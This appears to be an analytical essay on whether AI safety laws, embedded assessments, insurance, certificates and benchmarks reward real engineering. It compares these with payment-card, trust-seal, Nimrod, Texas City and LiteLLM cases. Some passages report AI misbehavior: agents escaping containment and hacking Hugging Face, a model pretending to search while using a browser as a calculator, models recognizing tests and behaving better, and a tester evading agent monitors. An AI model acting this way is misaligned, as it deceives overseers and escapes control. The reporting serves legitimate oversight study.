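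The first serious test of California's AI safety law, SB 53, went badly. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the episode did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most of the events the law counts as critical involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody can still show that a developer's test systems aren't properly isolated, and engineers elsewhere would want to know that.

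That failure is a problem even on the most sympathetic reading of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for future policy. The law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. If so, nobody should expect SB 53 to have improved engineering much in its first year, but the state should at least have learned about an escaped AI agent through it.

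Singer and colleagues recommend that California get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and might speed it up enormously. They think much depends on early decisions about which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials sort incident reports. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

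Two newer California laws cover AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 lets the state approve outside verifiers, and a developer that uses one can cite the audit in court if it is later sued over harm. Moses notes that the audit would be relevant to liability but would not settle it. This gives developers a reason to buy an audit, but those thinking mainly about a future lawsuit will want a favorable one. AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for their independence.

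California may soon require much more. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a statement from the Governor, the administration recommended in November that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It also recommended wider incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. These are proposals, and SB 53 as it stands mostly rewards documentation. If California adopted them, developers would for the first time have to satisfy independent testers as well as produce adequate documents.

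*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes SB 27, a California bill from December 2026 that would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the share of computing power that developers use for AI research. A spending minimum would reward developers for relabeling existing work as safety, which Dean and Larsen already worry about when developers only have to publish their spending totals.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Researchers probably can't learn about the laws' effects by comparing states that adopted them at different times, as they ordinarily could, because the same few developers operate in all three states and are unlikely to run a separate safety program for each.

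### The EU AI Act after the 2026 changes

The European Union's AI Act requires more engineering than SB 53 does, but the relevant parts don't apply yet. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act requires risk management, logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy and security. In most of these cases, the developer checks its own compliance through a procedure called internal control. The developer compares its quality system and technical documentation with the Act's requirements and signs a declaration, and no outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, and AI inside products such as medical devices follows the product's approval procedure.

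These duties were originally set to begin in August 2026. Changes agreed earlier that year postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days and sooner after a death. This requirement covers the same systems, so it will produce little evidence before the new dates.

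Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission could not fine them until August 2026, so there is very little enforcement to study.

Internal control rewards documents, although a developer would have to do real engineering to write them honestly. Incident reporting is more closely tied to outcomes, but regulators still depend on firms to report their own incidents. The postponement helps researchers by giving them until late 2027 to record how much testing and monitoring the affected companies do now. Without that baseline, it will be hard to tell whether the rules changed anything.

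### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside assessor who works in a developer's office can see things the developer would not report. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements, though no law required it.

Anthropic started in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all of its safety information public because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and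 publish reasoned conclusions.

Redaction has limited what readers can learn from the first results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers mostly have to trust METR's judgment, and METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

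OpenAI followed in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

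| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed in advance for each assessment |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence |
| What assessors can say about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
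| Publication | No veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition in Apollo's agreement, under which Apollo can publish something it hears informally only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This would apply, for example, if an OpenAI engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had failed for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI also can't demand that a finding be cut simply because it is embarrassing. These are decent protections for an assessor who already knows what to look for, but they are less useful for finding a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope.

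Independent audit access means that the assessor can obtain evidence the firm didn't select. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's in this respect because METR's staff can look for evidence themselves. OpenAI has chosen the training run that METR will study, though METR can set its own priorities within that run. Access alone isn't sufficient. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, also considers assessors' expertise and repeatable tests important. Another team can hardly repeat an analysis when the public version leaves out the evidence behind it.

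Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly so that OpenAI's own researchers can use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's assessment may still be the most likely to change some engineering, which suggests that an assessment can be useful without being fully independent.

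Outside testing has already led to fixes in one case. In March 2026, METR described a tester's attempt to get past the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which were fixed before METR published its account. None of the vulnerabilities seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk. The success was modest, and METR's account doesn't establish whether Anthropic's engineers would soon have found the same faults themselves. Still, nobody has shown that Local Law 144 or SB 53 led to any engineering change.

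Two months later, METR reviewed the automated research section of another Anthropic risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A more accurate report is useful, but revising it does not make the system itself safer. Future assessments would be more informative if they listed the faults the assessors found, which ones the developer repaired and how long the repairs took. The list could omit technical details and still let outsiders see whether the developer had fixed anything.

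These arrangements reward independent evidence, at least while the developers allow them. Both companies invited their assessors and can presumably decline to invite them back. An assessor that hopes to return next year has a reason to soften its criticism, even when its contract protects unfavorable findings.

### What insurers will cover

An insurer loses money when a customer's AI system causes a covered loss, so insurance could reward good engineering more directly than any of these rules. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

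An exclusion leaves the loss with the policyholder. A hospital whose liability policy excludes AI would have to pay for the harm its summarizing tool does to patients, so it might check the summaries more carefully. If the hospital couldn't pay, the patients would bear the loss, and Shavell's argument about firms with too few assets would apply.

Other insurers test an AI system before covering it. Munich Re has offered insurance on the performance of AI models since 2018. It assesses how well a model works and pays out if performance later falls below an agreed level. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering similar cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AICPA's certification partner, ties its insurance to a standard that includes repeated technical tests as well as written policies.

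Insurers offering this kind of cover reward independent evidence when they set the premium, and what they pay on a claim depends on outcomes. The combination is promising, but the limit Shavell described still applies, because an insurer can observe a summarizing tool's error rate much more easily than the alertness of the hospital's staff.

AI insurance policies are new, and public claims data don't yet show whether insured systems fail less often. Even if they do, that might only be because careful developers pass insurers' tests most easily.

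## Tests of whether certificates and scores track safety

Claims data may eventually show whether AI systems that pass an insurer's tests fail less often than others. But serious failures are rare, and a handful of them is very weak evidence about whether a certificate, test or other safety measure works.

### Rare incidents

Suppose the hospital's clinicians check *n* summaries against the underlying notes and find no dangerous errors. If the tool makes such an error with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean summaries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the clean run rules out only error rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 500 dangerous errors a year at a hospital that produces 50,000 summaries annually.

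Even this assumes the checks are independent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test cases often come in families of near-copies. If each family has 25 members and the results within it have a correlation of just 0.1, 300 cases carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones. Summaries of notes written by the same few doctors could have a similar problem.

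Showing that a safety measure has reduced the incident rate takes much more data. Suppose a firm expects λ incidents in the period before it adopts a measure, and the measure halves that number in an equally long period afterwards. If incidents occur independently, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(1.5λ). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations. Solving λ/2 = 2.8√(1.5λ) gives λ ≈ 47, so the firm needs to expect about 47 incidents before the change and 23 after it. Kaur's calculation for AI tests gives the same counts, since telling a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts from one that misbehaves on 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts for each model.

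A firm that expects one serious incident a year would need 47 years of records from before the change and another 47 from after it. Even if it knew its old incident rate exactly, it would need about 26 years of new data.

A manager can't prove from the firm's own record that safety spending worked. A year without incidents is weak evidence, because a firm that averages one incident a year has a 37% chance of a clean year, and halving the rate raises that only to 61%. Minor incidents are more common and easier to count, but they may have different causes from disasters, as the injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery illustrate. The compliance department can show its certificate to employers and customers the day it arrives, so in the two-task model, obtaining the certificate is the task they can reward.

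Pooling data across firms would make it easier to tell whether a measure reduces incidents. If 47 similar firms adopted it and 47 others didn't, one year could be enough, provided they all reported their incidents honestly. AI has few large developers and few published incident reports, so it is quicker to test the certificate itself, for example by checking whether a system with known faults can get one.

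### Payment-card certificates

Shops that accept payment cards must meet a security standard set by a council that Visa, MasterCard and other card companies formed. Every three months a commercial service scans each shop's website for weaknesses, and the shop fills in a questionnaire about its own practices. Large merchants may also need an on-site audit, but most online shops are assessed only through the scan and their own answers.

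Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a working online shop with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off. Six of the flaws concerned storage, such as keeping passwords in readable form, which no outside scan can check. An outside scan could detect the other 29, and the standard required merchants to fix 26 of those.

The researchers hired six scanning services, four of which the council had approved. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw switched on. The researchers then fixed only what the service told them to fix, and had it scan again until the shop passed.

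| Price of the service | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two services using the same scanner) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. The $2,995 service used the same scanner as the $495 one and left more flaws in place than the $250 one.

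All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. According to the paper's detailed results, five of them broke the council's scanning rules, but its abstract says that none fully complied.

Technical difficulty explains only some of the services' failures. None of the six noticed that the shop sent login details without encryption, or that an attacker could type database commands into its login forms. Their scanners seem to have looked for such flaws, since the shop's traffic records show tens of thousands of requests from them. Four specialized website scanners also missed most of these flaws. But all six services noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, and four of them still passed the shop.

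The researchers then checked 1,203 real websites that take card payments, looking for 17 flaws they could detect without disrupting the sites. On 86% of the sites, they found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but they didn't see the certificates. The 86% figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because the most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker could exploit only with a malicious script. Only 5% of sites had left their database open to the internet. The survey is good evidence that nobody enforces the standard strictly, but it has no comparison group of shops outside the scheme, so it can't show whether certification makes shops any safer.

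Scanning services have a commercial reason to be lenient when merchants choose and pay them, because strict services lose failing customers to lenient ones. In *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007), Jeremiah Grossman, an executive at an approved scanning company, described customers who disputed the severity of a flaw because they needed to pass. His company sent them to a competitor that it expected to be easier on them. The security consultant Rich Mogull said that merchants openly threatened to leave services that were too tough. These are only two people's accounts, but they fit the test shop's results for the open database. Anderson saw a similar incentive in the Common Criteria, where vendors also pay their evaluators.

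The council's general manager replied that scanning companies had to pass an "arduous" test of their tools. A council spokesperson said that no compliant organization had ever suffered a breach. The card processor CardSystems said it had received a seal of approval before thieves accessed the data of 40 million cardholders. According to the council, CardSystems wasn't compliant because it had been storing data that the standard forbids, and its audit was more than a year old by then. If every breach is taken to mean that the victim wasn't compliant, breaches can't be used to test whether certification works.

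By 2019 the council was doing more to check scanning companies. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it kept changing its own test sites so the companies couldn't learn the answers, and that it warned or removed companies after their customers complained. Complaints are a poor way to find lenient scanners, since a merchant who passes easily has little reason to complain.

Mogull also thought the standard was improving security despite its faults. For example, big retailers had begun encrypting data on their in-store payment terminals for the first time. So a poorly enforced certificate may still lead to some engineering.

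### Website trust seals

A certificate can also mislead because of who applies for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that websites display to reassure visitors about privacy. The data covered about half a million popular sites and came from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman served on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

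In SiteAdvisor's tests, 5.4% of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

The explanation is a selection effect. As in Akerlof's car market, visitors can't see quality, and a seal is most valuable to a site they would otherwise doubt. If dubious sites can get the seal without behaving better, they will apply for it more eagerly than good ones. Edelman used Bayes' rule to show that a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In the data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had TRUSTe's seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site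 slightly less after seeing it. Spence's condition, that a credential must be harder for worse applicants to get, evidently failed here. Edelman reported that TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments.

If visitors had worked this out, the seal would have become worthless and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggested that many visitors learn slowly, so later members could benefit from the early members' reputation. TRUSTe's membership fits this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of about 1,550 were by January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior, so the trend is less certain than the comparison with other sites.

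TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, that one of the four bad examples Edelman named had never held a seal, and that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification. The complaint about SiteAdvisor is partly fair. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and informed choice, so a member could flood people with email without breaking the rules. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and it was misleading for that purpose.

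TRUSTe also said every site it certified had to change something before it was certified. If so, certification may have improved these sites even though they remained worse than other sites. Edelman compared members with non-members and didn't follow sites through certification, so the study can't show whether they improved.

BBBOnline's privacy program, a stricter seal, did better. It examined applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 members in Edelman's data, about 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few members, the difference from other sites could be due to chance. The program was slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. A certifier that checks properly may attract few customers.

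### Safety scores for AI models

AI developers often publish scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these scores measured anything beyond a model's general ability. They did this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
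2. They found the weighted combination of these scores that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

Scores on a test of everyday moral knowledge had an 82% correlation with capability, and scores on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions had an 81% correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had a correlation with capability of between −28% and −43%. More capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Around half of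 the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

So a developer could raise many of its safety scores by training a larger model, without doing any extra safety engineering. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. The gains can still be real when a score correlates highly with capability. A more capable summarizing tool may omit fewer allergies, and the hospital would benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is any good. The models in the study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are long out of date, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the method would work just as well on current models.

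A score also depends on how the benchmark marks the answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on five benchmarks that all draw on developers' usage policies, and marked the answers to each benchmark's questions with all five scoring systems. On one set of questions, the benchmark's own scoring system rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while another rated only about 12% of the same answers unsafe. One model adapted for finance moved across nine places in the ranking, depending on the combination of questions and scoring system. A developer that can choose which benchmark to report may be able to get a better result that way, much as a merchant may by choosing a scanner.

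None of this shows whether a good score predicts good behavior once people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world behavior. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of predictions with what happened after several models in the GPT-5 series were released. One set came from the difficult prompts whose results OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. For the other, the researchers simulated deployment by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply.

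They then looked at kinds of misbehavior whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The system-card prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while simulation was right 92% of the time. OpenAI had no obvious interest in finding that a published safety score predicted so poorly. But developers choose difficult prompts to test how a model behaves in hard cases, so these prompts may be useful even if they forecast everyday behavior badly. The comparison also covers only a few releases of one company's models, and it relied on an AI grader to identify misbehavior.

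For GPT-5.4, simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, because many rates barely changed. Simulation also underestimated how often a model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual figure was 35.2.

Ordinary tests predict badly, perhaps partly because models can recognize them. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records of its behavior, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar monitoring, comparing how often the model mentions being tested during evaluations and in actual use. The report cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

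The better method also depends on the developer's own conversations, which are private. Outsiders can run simulations on a public collection of older conversations, but this gives much weaker evidence. In OpenAI's trial, those simulations identified the better-behaved of two models only 64% of the time.

### What a weak test can still catch

A flawed certification test or benchmark may still catch the worst cases, and the payment-card study offers some support for this. No scanning service passed the shop until its database stopped accepting a default login and its file directories were closed to browsing. Neither flaw turned up on any of the 1,203 real sites, whereas 14% of those sites had the unencrypted connections that every service missed. Merchants may have fixed the two flaws because the scanning services required it, although those flaws may just be rare everywhere.

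Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in AI safety benchmarks, whose rankings mostly matched at the top and bottom but differed in the middle. One of Google's Gemma models always ranked among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. A hospital could reasonably use such a benchmark to reject a terrible model, but it would learn much less when choosing between two ordinary ones. A developer whose model ranks in the middle has little reason to do more safety engineering for a score that might not move.

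A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. If an evaluator doesn't know whether a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower rate because, by Kaur's method, it is about 14 times as likely at that rate. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a single failure would be stronger evidence than a clean result. If they are one in 100,000 and half that, a clean result on 520 prompts is almost no evidence, and shifting the odds tenfold would take about 460,000 prompts without a failure.

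A weak test can catch the worst systems without detecting the most harmful outcomes. Simulation has the same limit. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could also pass, though it would be one of the worst systems to certify.

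Kaur argues that for rare harms, developers need more discriminating tests rather than longer lists of prompts. Suppose a team of expert testers can get dangerous help from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harmful response, for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its success rate on a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none publish the success rate.

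## Accident inquiries and case reports

After a serious failure, investigators can compare what an organization wrote about its safety with the actual state of its equipment. They usually learn far more than they could from a scan or a benchmark, but only about one organization at a time. Two inquiries, into a military aircraft and an oil refinery, describe safety paperwork that failed to prevent a disaster, for different reasons. A more recent case concerns AI software with disputed certificates.

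### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod already had a safety case, which was supposed to identify catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. According to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer BAE Systems produced the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team produced the third, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems and the ministry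 team judged the aircraft acceptably safe.

A pipe carrying very hot air from the engines ran through a compartment that fuel could reach, and the compartment had neither a fire detector nor an extinguisher. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the inquiry concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refueling and ignited on the pipe. Three design flaws played a crucial part. They came with the original aircraft in 1969, an extra hot-air duct in 1979 and a permanent refueling system in 1989.

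The safety case was meant to find such dangers, but it missed this one. *The Nimrod Review* found that BAE had handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and that QinetiQ had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described the deeper causes as organizational and managerial.

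The inquiry gives little evidence that the safety case took money or engineers away from the aircraft. The oldest flaw predated the safety case by more than 30 years, and nobody had been about to fix it. Haddon-Cave also criticized years of budget cuts and reorganization at the ministry, which could have weakened engineering with or without a safety case. The Review held that a competent safety case would have led people to deal with the fire risk and saved the aircraft. In the two-task model, documentation and engineering could have been complements here, but the ministry accepted documentation too poor to prompt the engineering work.

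The safety case may still have done some harm by reassuring people. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Officials who believed that a thorough review had just covered the aircraft's hazards would have had less reason to look at the ducts again. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as a documentary exercise rather than an analytical one, and notes that the ministry contracted out the work and accepted that BAE had completed it. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping such documents but making them shorter and having the people responsible for the aircraft write more of them, which would make it harder for an organization to buy a safety case without thinking about the hazards.

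### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its American refineries. BP formed and paid for the panel, and former Secretary of State James Baker chaired it. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, covered all five refineries. The panel examined how BP managed safety, while the Board investigated the explosion.

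Fewer BP workers were getting hurt in everyday accidents such as slips, trips and falls, which the industry classes under personal safety. In a passage quoted by Izundu, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken its declining injury rates for a sign that process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, was also acceptable.

The refinery's equipment gave operators very little warning of the danger. While restarting a tower that separated gasoline components, the operators overfilled it, partly because a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling as it rose. Hot liquid flowed into an old drum that vented to the open air, and the escaping fuel formed a cloud that ignited. The people who died were in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit. In 2002, engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapor, but managers chose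 a cheaper option.

The Board found organizational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP. The panel reported "material deficiencies" at all five refineries and, according to MarketWatch (2007), criticized BP for failing to provide the leadership, resources or structure that safety required. The panel's technical consultant, ABS Consulting, had found serious lapses in process safety, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* (2007).

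Texas City is a better example than the Nimrod of organizations rewarding whatever they can measure. The refinery's bonus scheme used the injury rate as its safety measure, and a manager could see that rate improve within a year. Process safety can't be judged that quickly, because explosions are so rare that a year without one means little. However, an injury rate is much better evidence of safety than a bad certificate, because it counts actual harm, and the panel accepted that BP's personal safety had improved significantly. BP was working on personal safety while neglecting process safety.

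It is less clear whether the first kind displaced the second, because BP was also cutting costs. After BP took over Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, it told its refineries to reduce fixed costs by 25%. A refinery with a smaller budget might have put off installing a flare even if nobody had published an injury rate.

The case is stronger evidence of underinvestment. BP later set aside $1.6 billion for claims arising from the explosion. A flare costing $10 million (an invented figure) would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of such a loss by about 0.6 percentage points over its lifetime. This suggests that a firm can neglect process safety even when it will eventually bear much of the cost. It doesn't prove that the decision was irrational, because BP could not have known in 2002 how large the loss would be.

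A better document wouldn't necessarily have been enough. At Texas City, unlike in the Nimrod case, the refinery's safety staff had written down the danger. They warned in their plan for 2005 that the site was likely to kill someone within the next 12 to 18 months, but managers did not act on the warning in time.

### LiteLLM's breach and Delve's certificates

LiteLLM is software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. By the end of March 2026, people were downloading it about 3.5 million times a day. Its website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that the start-up Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work.

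The weaknesses were in the system that built and published new releases. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identified three of them, and the attack exploited each one:

1. On March 19, 2026, attackers published altered versions of Trivy, a security scanner, according to its maintainer, Aqua Security. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy but had not been "pinned" to one checked version, so it ran an altered one.
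2. Every stage of the build shared one environment, so the altered scanner could reach information that only other stages needed.
3. The environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. With these, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on March 24 on PyPI, a public library of Python software.

The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. They searched the computers that installed them for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent what they found to the attackers. FutureSearch, the firm that first reported them to PyPI, said a bug in the malicious code had caused a crash that led to its discovery.

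Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package, were not affected. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image used pinned versions and did not rely on the compromised releases. The company had the same certificates however customers got the software, so the certificates can't explain why some customers were safe and others weren't.

No outside body has published an inquiry into the LiteLLM attack comparable to the Nimrod or Texas City reports, so the explanation comes mainly from the company, which hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A company has a reason to prefer a technical explanation to one that questions its management, but LiteLLM's repairs match the faults it described. It separated the stages of its build, began replacing long-lived passwords with temporary ones, and pinned more of its tools to fixed versions. By March 30,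 six days after the attack, it had published a new version through a rebuilt system.

The speed of the repairs suggests that LiteLLM could have taken at least some of these precautions before the attack. They were also ordinary security practice. But LiteLLM paused its releases to make the repairs, and engineers can fix a fault faster once an attack has exposed it. The repairs therefore suggest that the firm underinvested, but they don't show how much it should have spent.

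Much of the harm fell on outsiders. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its contractors in June, traced the breach to the malicious LiteLLM code. Most of the contractors had probably never heard of LiteLLM, and they had no say in how it stored its publishing passwords.

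#### The allegations against Delve

On March 18, six days before the attack, an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. In the article *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claimed to work for one of those clients and to have compared notes with others. Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims* and later statements.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
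|---|---|---|
| Audit conclusions | Delve wrote them before any independent review | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports |
| Evidence | Delve supplied invented records of meetings and tests | Delve supplied templates of a kind that is standard in the industry |
| Auditors | Nearly all clients used firms that approved whatever Delve sent them | Clients can choose their own auditor or an established firm from Delve's network |

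Some of the surrounding facts are undisputed. Client information did leak. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* that Delve's chief executive confirmed this but maintained that the audit reports were valid. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, and one of Delve's founders described this as parting ways. Delve offered its customers free re-audits, and LiteLLM decided to seek new certificates through another company, Vanta. None of this proves fraud, since a company might do the same to calm worried customers.

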